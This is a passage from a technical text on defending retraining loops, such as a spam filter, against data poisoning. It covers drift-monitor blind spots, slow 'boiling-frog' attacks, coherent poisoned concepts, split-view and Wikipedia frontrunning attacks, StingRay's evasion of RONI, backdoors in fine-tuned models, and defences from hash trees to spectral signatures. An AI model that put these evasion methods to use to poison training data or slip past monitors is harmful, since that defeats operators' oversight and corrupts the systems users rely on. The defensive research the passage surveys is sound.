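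Suppose that both windows cover 24 hours and slide continuously, and that a spammer sends 240 messages between 2 and 3 a.m. every day and none at other times. Every 24-hour window contains 240 of these messages, whenever it begins, so the detector finds no difference between windows even though the mail at 2:30 a.m. is very different from the mail at noon.

The spammer cannot start this pattern unnoticed, however, because on the first day the newer window contains the 240 messages and the older one does not. To stay hidden, the pattern must have been present when monitoring began, or must grow so slowly that each step is no larger than chance variation. Suppose an attacker's share of the mail grows by half a percentage point a night. This adds at most 0.005 to the gap between consecutive nights, well below the threshold of 0.019. Against a fixed reference window, the total increase could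 reach 0.02 by the fourth night, which is above the threshold. With a fixed reference, though, every lasting legitimate change also keeps raising alarms until the operator updates the reference.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theorem by running five window set-ups on five kinds of artificial stream, 500 times each, with 1,000 examples per stream. The results matched the theorem in 24 of the 25 combinations. For periodic change, they recorded the smallest p-value anywhere in the stream (a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if nothing had changed). With two sliding windows, it was usually between 0.27 and 0.39, well above the 0.05 at which a monitor might raise an alarm. With a growing reference window, it was practically zero.

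This suggests combining detectors that miss different kinds of change, since a change then goes undetected only if every detector misses it. Sliding windows miss changes that repeat forever, while a growing reference window misses only changes that stop after the initial period. No change does both, so with unlimited data the pair would catch every change. With finite data, each detector adds its own false alarms, and small changes can still be indistinguishable from noise.

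An operator can also use a blind spot on purpose, to make a monitor ignore expected changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly patterns. With one-day windows they detected the weekends, while with one-week windows they mainly detected the leak. An attacker who knew that a monitor ignored weekly patterns could try to hide an attack in one.

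The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, applied to one feature at a time, misses changes in how features are related, however well the windows are chosen. Suppose that half of all messages contain a link and, independently, half come from new senders. If an attack changed the data so that all messages from new senders contained a link and no others did, both shares would still be one half and neither test would detect the change.

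### Scattered poison and coherent poison

The effect of poisoning depends on how the attacker arranges the poison as well as on the amount. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish poisoned instances from poisoned concepts. Poisoned instances are separate corrupted examples, such as 300 unrelated messages with the wrong labels. At low rates, a noise filter may remove some of them. Korycki and Krawczyk expect them to slow the response to real drift without causing false alarms. A poisoned concept is a group of similar examples, such as 300 invoices from one invented company, all with the same label. Because these examples are alike, they look like a new kind of mail that the model should learn, and a filter that looks for outliers may accept them.

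The researchers tested five standard drift detectors on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples, always with the same type of classifier. They flipped the labels of 5–25% of the examples, or inserted 10 to 100 fake concepts of 250 examples each. As the share of flipped labels rose, accuracy in many cases approached random guessing. With enough fake concepts, accuracy fell below random guessing for all five detectors.

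Even 100 fake concepts contain only 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the smallest streams, so a small amount of coherent poison did more damage than a large amount of scattered poison. The classifier was much more robust with Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector, which learns what the stream normally looks like and gives less weight to examples that fit badly.

### The limits of learning from the stream alone

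A model that learns only from its data stream cannot always distinguish poisoned data from legitimate change. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved this for a common family of methods. Their model receives a sequence of batches, which they call tasks. After each one, it adjusts its parameters to fit the new data, with a penalty, chosen by the defender, for moving far from their previous values.

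Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways. A frequent attack poisons a constant fraction of the batches, while an infrequent one poisons a fixed number, however many batches there are. An attack is unbounded if the allowed size of each poisoning grows at least in proportion to the number of batches, and bounded if it grows more slowly. A shifted attack moves the average of the data, while a non-shifted one adds disturbances that average to zero. They then ask whether the model's error shrinks to zero as batches accumulate.

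| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee that the error vanishes |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No guarantee that the error vanishes |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | The error vanishes if the defender checks consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | The error vanishes, and a well-chosen penalty speeds this up |

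A model with one parameter is enough to prove the negative results. Suppose it has to learn a number whose true value is 10. It starts at 0 and, after each batch, moves halfway towards the value in that batch. With clean data it goes to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and on towards 10. If an attacker adds 2 to every batch, it goes to 6, 9, 10.5 and on towards 12. A stronger penalty makes the steps smaller but does not change the value the model approaches. A penalty strong enough to stop the model short of 12 would also stop it from correcting its starting error on clean data. The poisoned stream is also identical to a clean stream whose true value is 12.

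Large non-shifted disturbances succeed because averaging over T batches reduces the variance of random noise by at most a factor of T, so noise whose variance grows as fast as T never averages out.

In the theorem's proof, the attacker poisons every batch, which few real attackers could do. Someone who added 2 to only a tenth of the batches would shift a simple long-run average by 0.2, a lasting error that might be tolerable. The theorem also covers only models that learn from the stream in this particular way. An operator with trusted reference data has an independent measurement of the true value and can tell whether it is 10 or 12.

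### Checking consecutive updates

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose checking the model's last two updates. A single large update could mean either that a poisoned batch has pushed the model away from the truth or that an honest batch is pulling it back after earlier poisoning.

The same one-parameter model has settled at 10 when it receives one poisoned batch with the value 30, followed by honest batches with the value 10. The model moves to 20, then 15, then 12.5, so its updates are +10, −5 and −2.5. The last two are honest corrections, but an operator who looked only at the size of each update might suspect them. In this simple case, Hu and Duan's score is the absolute value of twice the latest update minus the previous update. The scores are 20, 20 and 0, which are the sizes of the differences between consecutive batches, because the model's earlier state cancels out. In larger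 models, this cancellation requires matrices that account for how strongly each batch affects each parameter.

The defender raises an alarm when the score is far above its recent average. Because the score does not show which of the two batches contained the poison, the algorithm reverts both updates. In the linear case that Hu and Duan analyse, with K poisoned batches among T, their bound on the final error is proportional to K²/T, so twice as many poisoned batches require a sequence four times as long for the same bound.

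The check cannot stop frequent, shifted poisoning. In the example, if every batch from now on has the value 30, the score is 20 for the first of them and 0 for the rest, because consecutive batches then have the same value.

Hu and Duan split each of two image collections into 100 batches and poisoned ten of them. They flagged any score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores, and caught all ten attacks in both collections. In one collection, accuracy stayed fairly stable during the attack, so an operator who watched only accuracy might have missed it. However, the poisoning in that collection added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that described every training image. This is a crude attack, and a subtler one would give a weaker signal.

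The mathematical guarantee assumes a linear model, an attacker who alters only the labels, and one true relation that never changes. The last assumption rules out real drift, which is the main reason to retrain. A legitimate jump from 10 to 30 would produce the same score as the attack. The check also worked in one experiment on a small neural network trained from scratch, but the researchers leave large networks to future work. Neither the theorem nor the experiments show that it would protect a large language model.

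Whether attacks are rare depends on the system. Pawlak and colleagues think the most realistic attacker can reach only one task in a sequence. That seems plausible for a company that buys each batch of data from a different supplier. But users of the mail filter can contribute to every batch, so its provider has to expect frequent attacks.

### How to respond to an alarm

An alarm is a reason to investigate and to quarantine the new data, keeping it out of training until someone knows why it changed. The alarm does not make the newest data more trustworthy than the old. The mail provider could check which messages caused the gap and whether a few accounts sent or labelled most of them. Staff could also label a random sample of recent messages, and the provider could test the current filter on it. If the filter still does well, the drift is probably harmless and retraining can wait. If it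 does badly on the staff-labelled sample, the provider has good reason to retrain. If users' labels often differ from those of staff, the provider should keep the users' labels out of training for longer.

Delaying retraining reduces accuracy when the data has changed, because the old model stays in service. In Dasari's experiments on a stream of network traffic, average accuracy after the change was 28.7% without retraining and 84.4% with retraining on a fixed schedule. On loan data the figures were 48.9% and 70.4%. A short delay did much less harm. On the artificial stream, lengthening the wait for a new model from 11 to 520 examples lowered the fixed schedule's accuracy by less than one percentage point when the change was lasting, but by almost five points when the data kept switching back and forth. A quarantine of limited length may therefore be acceptable where a permanent freeze is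 not.

The same experiments suggest that an alarm is often a poor trigger even without an attacker. After an abrupt change in the artificial data, the fixed schedule reached 70.3% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for the error-rate trigger and 61.4% for ADWIN. The fixed schedule also did better under gradual change, while alarms did slightly better when the data kept switching, though that difference could have been chance. Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that correct labels arrive immediately, an assumption that favors the alarms. A fixed schedule also has a security advantage, because an attacker cannot trigger retraining early or prevent it by manipulating the monitor, although they can learn when it will happen.

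Dasari also found that when the model adjusted itself after every example, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. Such a model needs no retraining trigger, so attackers have none to manipulate, but it learns from each example before anyone can quarantine it.

How long to wait before retraining depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining, the harm from the model's mistakes and its expected future performance. The risk of poisoning can go into the same calculation. Suppose the old filter makes 200 extra mistakes a day after a change, and an investigation takes three days. Waiting causes 600 extra mistakes. If a poisoned filter would make 2,000 extra mistakes a day for five days before anyone noticed, it would cause 10,000. If the investigation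 would find the poison, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 6%.

Attackers can also exploit a quarantine by triggering repeated alarms to keep the old filter in service. The provider therefore needs a deadline, after which it retrains on older data it still trusts and recent messages its own staff have labelled.

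## Data integrity: what hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

An operator who falls back on older data after an alarm has to assume that nobody has altered it. If an insider relabelled a few thousand of last year's messages in the mail provider's store, a drift monitor checking today's batch would not detect the change. Hashes, signatures and provenance records can expose such tampering. They are much less help against users who submit poisoned data through the normal interface, because nobody alters that data after it is submitted.

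### Genuine data can still be poison

People often run together four properties of data:

- Its bytes are unchanged, so the file is identical to one that someone recorded earlier. A hash can establish this.
- It comes from the person or organisation named as its source. A digital signature can establish this, as long as nobody else has the signing key.
- Its history is on record. This is what a provenance record is for.
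- Its content is harmless, so training on it will not teach the model anything an attacker wants. No hash, signature or provenance record can establish this.

The owner of a file signs it by combining its hash with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the resulting signature, but only someone with the private key can make one.

Suppose the provider's mail app signs every label with a key that belongs to the user's account. A spammer opens an account, sends an advertisement to it and presses "not spam". The app signs the label. The provider checks the signature, hashes the message and records the account and the time. The signature is valid and the records are accurate, but the mislabeled message still poisons the training data.

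Official definitions can also blur these properties. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, quotes an American intelligence services definition of data integrity as the degree to which data can be trusted because of its provenance and its conformance with business rules. The spammer's label would rate well on both criteria. The guidance is clearer about content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a photograph or other media file. It quotes a warning that this metadata alone cannot show whether the content is "true".

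### Hashing, signing and checking a batch

The mail provider could protect each night's batch as follows:

1. At midnight the collection server closes the batch of 10,000 messages, with their labels, accounts and times, and accepts no more changes.
2. The server hashes each record with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits.
3. It combines these hashes into one hash for the whole batch and writes that into a short manifest, with the date and the number of records.
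4. A separate service signs the manifest. The private key never leaves this service, so someone who breaks into the training machines cannot sign a replacement.
5. The provider puts the batch and manifest in storage that the training machines can read but not change. If staff later correct a label, they add a new signed record and leave the old one in place.
6. Before training, a machine copies the batch, recomputes the hashes from its copy and checks the signature. It then trains on that same copy, because an attacker could otherwise swap the file between the check and the training.

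If the check fails, the NSA advises the provider to abort the training run and audit the whole database for changes. It also advises each person who revises a dataset to sign their revision, which makes it easier to find whose account made a bad change.

The signature matters because a hash alone gives little protection against a deliberate attack. If the provider kept each hash next to its file, an insider who could edit the file could also replace the hash.

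This protection starts when the server computes the hashes. Someone who alters messages before the batch closes gets a valid hash and signature for the altered version. Having the app sign each label as the user presses the button closes most of that gap, though a thief with the user's unlocked phone could still produce valid signatures.

### Finding the record that changed

With a single hash for the batch, the provider can tell that something changed, but not which of the 10,000 records it was. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this. For eight messages, the provider hashes each message, then joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get four. Repeating this gives two hashes and then one, called the root, which depends on every message.

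If someone changes message 6, the provider can find the change by rebuilding the tree from the current data and comparing it with the original. The roots differ. One level down, the hashes for messages 1–4 match but those for 5–8 do not. Below that, the hashes for 7–8 match but those for 5–6 do not, and one more comparison leads to message 6. A tree for 10,000 records has 14 levels below the root, so the same search takes 14 steps. The provider must have kept the original tree, because with only the root it could tell that the batch had changed but not where.

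A tree also lets an outsider check one record without seeing the others. In the eight-message tree, an auditor who has the root and message 6 needs three more hashes to recompute the root: those for message 5, for messages 7–8 and for messages 1–4. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) explains that the number of hashes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. For the provider's whole store of 1,010,000 messages, the auditor would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

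### Exposing rewritten history

An insider who controls both the store and the signing service can defeat everything described so far. They could relabel messages in a batch from last March, rebuild its tree and sign the new root, and the next check before training would pass.

To expose this, the provider can keep an append-only log, which lets it add entries but not secretly change or remove them. Each night it adds that night's manifest, builds a hash tree over all the entries and sends the root to an outside auditor. Suppose the auditor saved the root after night 8 and returns after night 12. The provider supplies one hash that covers nights 9–12. The auditor combines it with the saved root, and the result should equal the new root. If anyone has altered the entry for night 3 since the auditor saved the root, the new root is no longer built from the saved one, and the insider cannot find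 a hash that makes the result match.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a log that auditors can check without trusting whoever runs it. The logger must prove to them that each event is still there and that the log is consistent with what they saw before. This works only if someone outside the insider's control has kept an old root. Otherwise, the insider can rebuild the entire log without being detected.

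An untrusted operator can also show different logs to different people. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* describes this as unavoidable. Each user can verify that their own view only grows, but two users' views can still differ. Auditors therefore need to compare the roots they each see.

Web security already relies on logs of this kind. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* specifies a system in which issuers enter certificates in public logs. The logs do not stop an issuer from making a false certificate, but they let the site's real owner discover it. A log of training data would not stop false entries either, so it would preserve the spammer's mislabelled advertisement along with everything else.

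Append-only storage can also conflict with the need to delete data, for instance when a user closes an account. The NSA guidance acknowledges that operators may have to remove older material. The provider can avoid this conflict by logging only hashes of messages. It can then delete a message and add a signed entry recording the deletion, without invalidating the hash tree.

| Measure | Whom it stops or exposes | Who can get past it |
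|---|---|---|
| Hash stored beside the data | Nobody acting deliberately with write access, though it catches accidental damage | Anyone who can replace both the file and the hash |
| Signed hash | Anyone who alters stored or delivered data without the signing key | Anyone who alters data before signing or controls the key |
| Read-only storage | An insider or AI agent with ordinary access to the training machines | The storage administrator |
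| Labels signed by users | Someone who forges labels in other people's names | Users who sign false labels themselves |
| Append-only log with outside auditors | An insider who rewrites old batches, even with the signing key | Anyone whose poison was already in the batch when the provider logged it |

### Web pages that change after indexing

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can exploit the delay between the listing and the download. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and serve a different image from the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainer saw one image and later users receive another.

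An attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of links to about 408 million images, for $60 a year. That is roughly 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller and older collection of faces. Older lists contain more expired domains, but new ones are exposed too. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1% of the images in COYO-700M on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired in that time.

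To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired sites for each of ten datasets, logged the requests and returned only "not found" errors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted.

The attacker cannot change the captions, so the researchers tested whether changing images alone is enough. They chose captions in LAION-400M whose images were on sites they could have bought for a total of $1,000, replaced those images in their own copy and trained a model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of trials. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, block a harmless picture, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

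Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. They searched two datasets for sites whose owner and images had both changed, and found nothing malicious. The closest match was a site whose new owner answered every request with an advertisement.

A hash stops this attack completely if the maintainer computes it when first listing the image and the user checks it after downloading. The attacker's image has a different hash, so the user's software discards it.

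Hash checks also reject images that have changed for innocent reasons. A site may recompress its images or upload sharper versions, and either change alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million available images, most or all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small changes to an image, would keep more of the data, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match one.

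The mail provider doesn't have this problem because it stores the messages themselves and never has to fetch them again. It would if it also trained on, say, the web pages linked in spam.

Since the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets have published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also updated img2dataset, the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged, so that it can check the hashes. But users have to switch this check on, and three large datasets released after the warning came without hashes. Published hashes may also go unused. Two older face datasets had included them for years, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

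### Edits timed before a snapshot

Other datasets contain the content itself, copied at a particular moment. Many language models are trained on copies of Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false statement inserted at a random time will probably be gone before the next copy. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead time the edit to just before the copy is made, an attack they call frontrunning.

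English Wikipedia makes its copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copies articles in order of ID number, at nearly the same speed each time, and takes almost a day. The researchers could predict when the software would reach a given article from the timing of the previous copy, usually to within about 30 minutes. After allowing for uncertainty about the true time, they assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of when an article was copied. About 32% of the reversals they examined took longer than an hour.

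An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article before it is copied, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to remove the edit. The researchers estimated that, with the best timing, malicious edits could get into 6.5% of the articles in the copy. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied.

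The 6.5% estimate involved no edits to Wikipedia. It also leaves out the limits on editing speed and the bans that would stop anyone vandalising so many pages, so it does not forecast what an attacker could do. But an attacker may need to alter only a few hundred articles, and can try again on any edit that volunteers remove too soon.

Hashes do not help here, because the false statement is already on the page when Wikipedia copies it. Anyone who checks a download against the copy's hash can verify only that it matches the poisoned version. The same is true of the mail filter, where users' false labels are already in the batch when the collection server hashes it.

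Changing when articles are copied and released is a better defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so a malicious edit would have only about a 10% chance of being live when its page was copied. The researchers also suggest holding the finished copy for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. About half of reversals on English Wikipedia happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day hold would cut the share of vandalism that survives from about 50% to 10%. Neither defence does much against an edit so subtle that no volunteer objects to it.

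The mail provider could likewise hold each batch for a day and remove the labels of any account it suspends in the meantime. Its filter would then learn about new spam a day later. The delay would be a much bigger problem for Cursor, whose loop depends on fresh data.

### Signed records from data to model

Protecting the data does not show that the finished model was trained on it. A company that rents machines from a cloud provider might send a clean dataset and get back a model trained on something else. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system built at Intel Labs that records each step from data to model.

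In Atlas, software beside each stage hashes the stage's inputs and outputs. The stage runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. When the stage finishes, the software signs a record of the hashes, settings and code, using a key generated inside the protected area. Each record also contains the hash of the previous stage's record, so the records form a chain. Atlas stores this chain in an append-only log. Trusted execution environments can also attest to the machine that runs an acceptance test.

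Suppose the mail provider has one company clean a batch and another train on it. If someone swaps the file in between, the hash of the file used for training will not match the hash recorded after cleaning. If someone skips the cleaning, its record will be missing from the chain. After an incident, the provider could also use the chain to find every model that was trained on a particular batch.

Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in the researchers' tests. The time needed to check the records grows in proportion to the size of the model, but caching earlier results and running some checks in parallel cut that time by up to half. Caching should suit a nightly retraining loop, where most of the data and code stay the same between runs.

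These measurements come from fine-tuning two fairly small language models, and Spoczynski and colleagues call the results preliminary. In their security analysis, they explain why attacks should fail, but they report no attempts to attack the system. Users also have to trust the hardware and whoever runs the log. Support for attesting graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, was still incomplete.

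### Proving the training itself

A mathematical proof can replace some of this trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data used in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to fine-tuning a language model. The trainer first commits to a dataset by publishing the root of a hash tree over it, and names a public starting model and a training procedure. The trainer then proves that each update followed that procedure and used data from that tree. The system combines the proofs for each step into one.

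The finished proof takes up about 4–6 megabytes, and anyone can check it in less than 200 milliseconds. Producing it takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step, so proving 1,000 steps one after another would take between about five and nine hours. That delay might be acceptable in a nightly loop, but probably not in one as fast as Cursor's. The method also covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, and it replaces some of the arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove but made the model slightly worse at predicting text. The paper includes long passages on unrelated Wi-Fi sensing research, so its figures deserve some caution until another group reproduces them.

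The proof can show that the trainer respected a quota on how much data came from each source, which could help directly against poisoning. A mail provider, for example, could prove that no supplier had provided more than 1% of the examples. But 1% of a large dataset might be more than enough for a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of examples. Apart from this quota check, a trainer can obtain a valid proof for poisoned data as easily as for clean data.

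### What the NSA and its partners advise

The May 2025 guidance combines most of these measures. The NSA wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Besides hashes and signed revisions, the agencies recommend a signed, append-only record of data changes, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. They also say operators should handle user feedback as securely as the original training data and retest the model each time they add more feedback.

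For listed web datasets, the agencies adopt the defence proposed by Carlini and colleagues, in which maintainers publish hashes and users discard any data that fails the check. Data crawled from the open web has no trusted original to hash, so the agencies suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different sites. They advise organisations that cannot check such data properly not to use it for now. They also want suppliers to certify that their datasets contain no known compromised data. Buyers can then hold the supplier responsible for that claim, but the certificate does not cover poisoned data that nobody has discovered.

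The agencies recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers, which could break many older schemes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the newer American post-quantum standards are unaffected.

The guidance is less convincing on harmful content than on tampering. It says that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may hold for careless attackers, but a boiling-frog attack is slow by design. An operator who followed this rule would tend to dismiss patient attacks as drift, even though these are the most worrying attacks for a retraining loop.

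If there are only a few poisoned examples, the agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers them and the model "forgets" them. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this may do little against a backdoor.

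## Finding poisoned examples by their content or effect

If clean data cannot outweigh a backdoor, an operator can try to find the poisoned examples and remove them before training. A drift monitor examines a whole batch, so the operator needs methods that score single examples or small groups. Some analyze the content of an example, while others look for its trace inside a trained model or measure its effect on the model's answers.

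### Checking the example itself

Written rules are the simplest check. The mail provider could refuse to train on messages with hidden text, on messages of more than 50,000 words, or on labels from accounts less than a week old. Writing these rules takes someone who knows what earlier attacks looked like, but no trusted data. An attacker who learns a rule can usually create poisoned examples that pass it.

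Outlier detection looks for anything unusual instead of known warning signs. One common version has three steps:

1. Software turns each message into a list of numbers, such as how often it uses each word.
2. It measures the distance from each new message to its ten nearest neighbours in older data.
3. It flags the 1% of new messages that lie furthest from their neighbours.

The older data has to be mostly clean, because new poison will have close neighbours if similar poison is already in it. Comparing messages only within one batch would miss poison such as the 300 fake invoices, because they would be one another's nearest neighbours.

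This kind of outlier detection also ignores labels, so it would miss the spammer who marks their own advertisement as "not spam". An operator who pays people to label data can give each item to three of them at random and take the majority answer. If an attacker controls 1% of the labellers, the chance that they control at least two of the three assigned to an item is about 0.03%. The mail provider cannot show private mail to strangers, but it can compare labels on near-identical messages sent to many users. If 400 people report an advertisement and five accounts approve it, those five labels are suspect. This check relies on an honest majority rather than trusted data, and it fails if the spammer sends the advertisement only to their own accounts.

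### Nine true alarms and a hundred false ones

Suppose 10 of the night's 10,000 messages are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned messages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It will flag 9 poisoned messages and about 100 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged messages are poisoned.

Someone then has to decide what to do with the 109 messages. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than three and a half hours a night. The provider's staff may have no right to read private mail, and reading a message may not show whether it is poisoned, since some people do want advertisements.

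Grouping the alarms by account can help. If one account supplied all ten poisoned messages, nine of its ten labels would be flagged, while an honest account with ten labels would average 0.1 flags. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the messages across ten accounts. The provider could also require two detectors to agree. If both had the same error rates and their mistakes were independent, false alarms would fall from 100 to 1, and the pair would still catch about eight of the ten poisoned messages. But two detectors that look for unusual mail will often make the same mistakes.

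If the provider discards everything the detector flags, it will lose more of the honest mail that is unusual. Losing a random 1% of honest mail would do little harm. But suppose 50 of the night's messages are in Welsh and the detector flags 20 of them because few others resemble them. If this happens every night, the filter loses 40% of its Welsh examples. It gets worse at classifying Welsh mail and sends more of it to junk folders, where users seldom correct the mistake. The provider should therefore measure how much of each kind of mail the detector removes, as well as the total.

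If the detector misses one poisoned message a night, the attacker who needed 25 nights to store 250 backdoored messages would now need 250 nights. Such a detector therefore mainly delays the attack. The delay may be shorter than this calculation suggests, because an attacker who works out which messages get through can send more like them.

### Traces inside the model

An ordinary-looking message can still leave an unusual trace in a model trained on it. A neural network turns each message into lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to its answer. A backdoor that makes spam pass as legitimate needs a strong internal signal for its cue, to override everything else that marks the message as spam. The spectral signatures method, published by Tran, Li and Madry in 2018, looks for that signal:

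1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take every message labelled "not spam" and record its activations in one of the network's last layers.
3. Subtract the average, so that each message becomes a point relative to the centre.
4. Find the direction in which these points vary most.
5. Score each message by its squared distance from the centre along that direction, remove the highest-scoring messages and train again.

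Suppose honest messages have a variance of 1 in the direction of the backdoor's signal and no more than 1.2 in any other direction. The poisoned messages lie 8 units from the honest average. If they make up 1% of the messages labelled "not spam", they raise the variance in their direction to about 1.63, so the method picks that direction. A typical poisoned message scores about 63 and a typical honest one about 1. If 0.1% are poisoned, the variance rises to only 1.06, and the method may instead pick a harmless direction, such as the difference between newsletters and personal mail.

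Spectral signatures need no separate clean data, but the operator has to estimate how many messages are poisoned to decide how many to remove. A related method, activation clustering, splits the activations for each label into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspect. Legitimate mail also falls into groups, so someone has to inspect the suspect group or compare it with trusted examples.

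An attacker who knows about these methods can add some messages that contain the cue but have the correct label. The cue alone then no longer predicts the label, which should weaken the internal signal but may also make the backdoor less reliable. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, mentions the need for a small clean dataset mainly for defences that examine or repair a finished model.

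### Rejecting messages that do damage

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) measures how training on a message affects a spam filter, rather than examining the message's content. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues introduced it in 2008 to protect SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how strongly it suggests spam.

In the paper's main attack, the attacker sends spam that contains a whole dictionary. Recipients correctly mark it as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Using 90,000 common words from online newsgroups, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. That 1% understates how much text the attack adds. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as the whole original dataset.

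RONI tests each new message in four steps:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from a pool of labelled mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many fewer test messages the second filter classifies correctly.
4. Do this for five random draws, average the results and reject the new message if the loss is large.

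On average, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two therefore caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary ones. The small training sets help, because one message can hardly change a filter trained on a million others.

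In the same group's larger test two years later, RONI again caught every dictionary message but also rejected about 3% of honest mail. For the mail provider, that would be 300 messages a night. Training took about a hundred times as long, although the researchers had not tried to speed it up. They also warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because these differ from the mail the filter was trained on.

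RONI needs test messages with trustworthy labels, and it can detect only damage that shows up on those messages. Nelson and colleagues describe a "focused" attack, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words that the message is likely to use. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targeted messages. In the 2008 experiment, RONI could not tell these attack messages from ordinary spam. In the later test, it caught 7% of them when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words and 25% when the attacker knew every word. The test messages seldom resembled the targeted message, so the filter's accuracy on them barely changed.

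### Harmless alone, harmful together

An attacker can also keep the effect of each example too small to measure. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 0.90, and the attacker's scam scores 0.96. Each poisoned message lowers the scam's score by 0.002 and is unlikely to change how the filter classifies any of RONI's test messages. But forty of them lower the score to 0.88, so the filter no longer blocks the scam.

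Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues used this principle in an attack called StingRay, described in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). To get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, the attacker collects harmless apps that resemble it and adds ten of the malicious app's features to each, such as requests for certain permissions. The altered apps still do nothing malicious, so most honest labellers will call them harmless. The attacker tries each one on their own copy of the detector and drops any that noticeably reduces its accuracy. They keep adding apps until the copy accepts the malicious one.

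About half the attacks on the malware detector succeeded, using 77 poisoned apps on average and lowering its overall performance by about 1%. RONI reversed none of the successful attacks it could be tested on, and none on another system, which predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. Suciu and colleagues also tried a variant of RONI that measures each example's effect on the attacker's target. It reversed 15% of the attacks on the malware detector and 40% on the exploit predictor, but it cut the predictor's performance to about two-thirds of its original level. An operator can use this variant only after discovering which item the model got wrong.

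The comparison is incomplete because RONI often timed out on the malware data, leaving only 97 successful attacks on which the researchers could test the defences. They did not try RONI on their image data, where it would have required training more than 50,000 models. For the comparison, they also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system. When the attacker knew at most 60% of the malware detector's features, no more than 12% of attacks succeeded. Keeping some features secret may therefore help more than RONI.

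### Estimating influence from random subsets

The influence of a training example is usually defined as how much the model would change without it. Attackers can hide the influence of poisoned examples by sending more than they need. If five poisoned messages are enough and the attacker sends ten, removing any one changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in a poisoned image dataset, where a random half of the data could be removed without changing the model's wrong answer.

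They therefore measure the effect of adding an example to random subsets of different sizes. In a subset that happens to contain only four of the poisoned messages, adding a fifth makes the difference. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose one wrong answer to explain.
2. Train many models, each on a random subset of the data.
3. Record how strongly each model favours the wrong answer.
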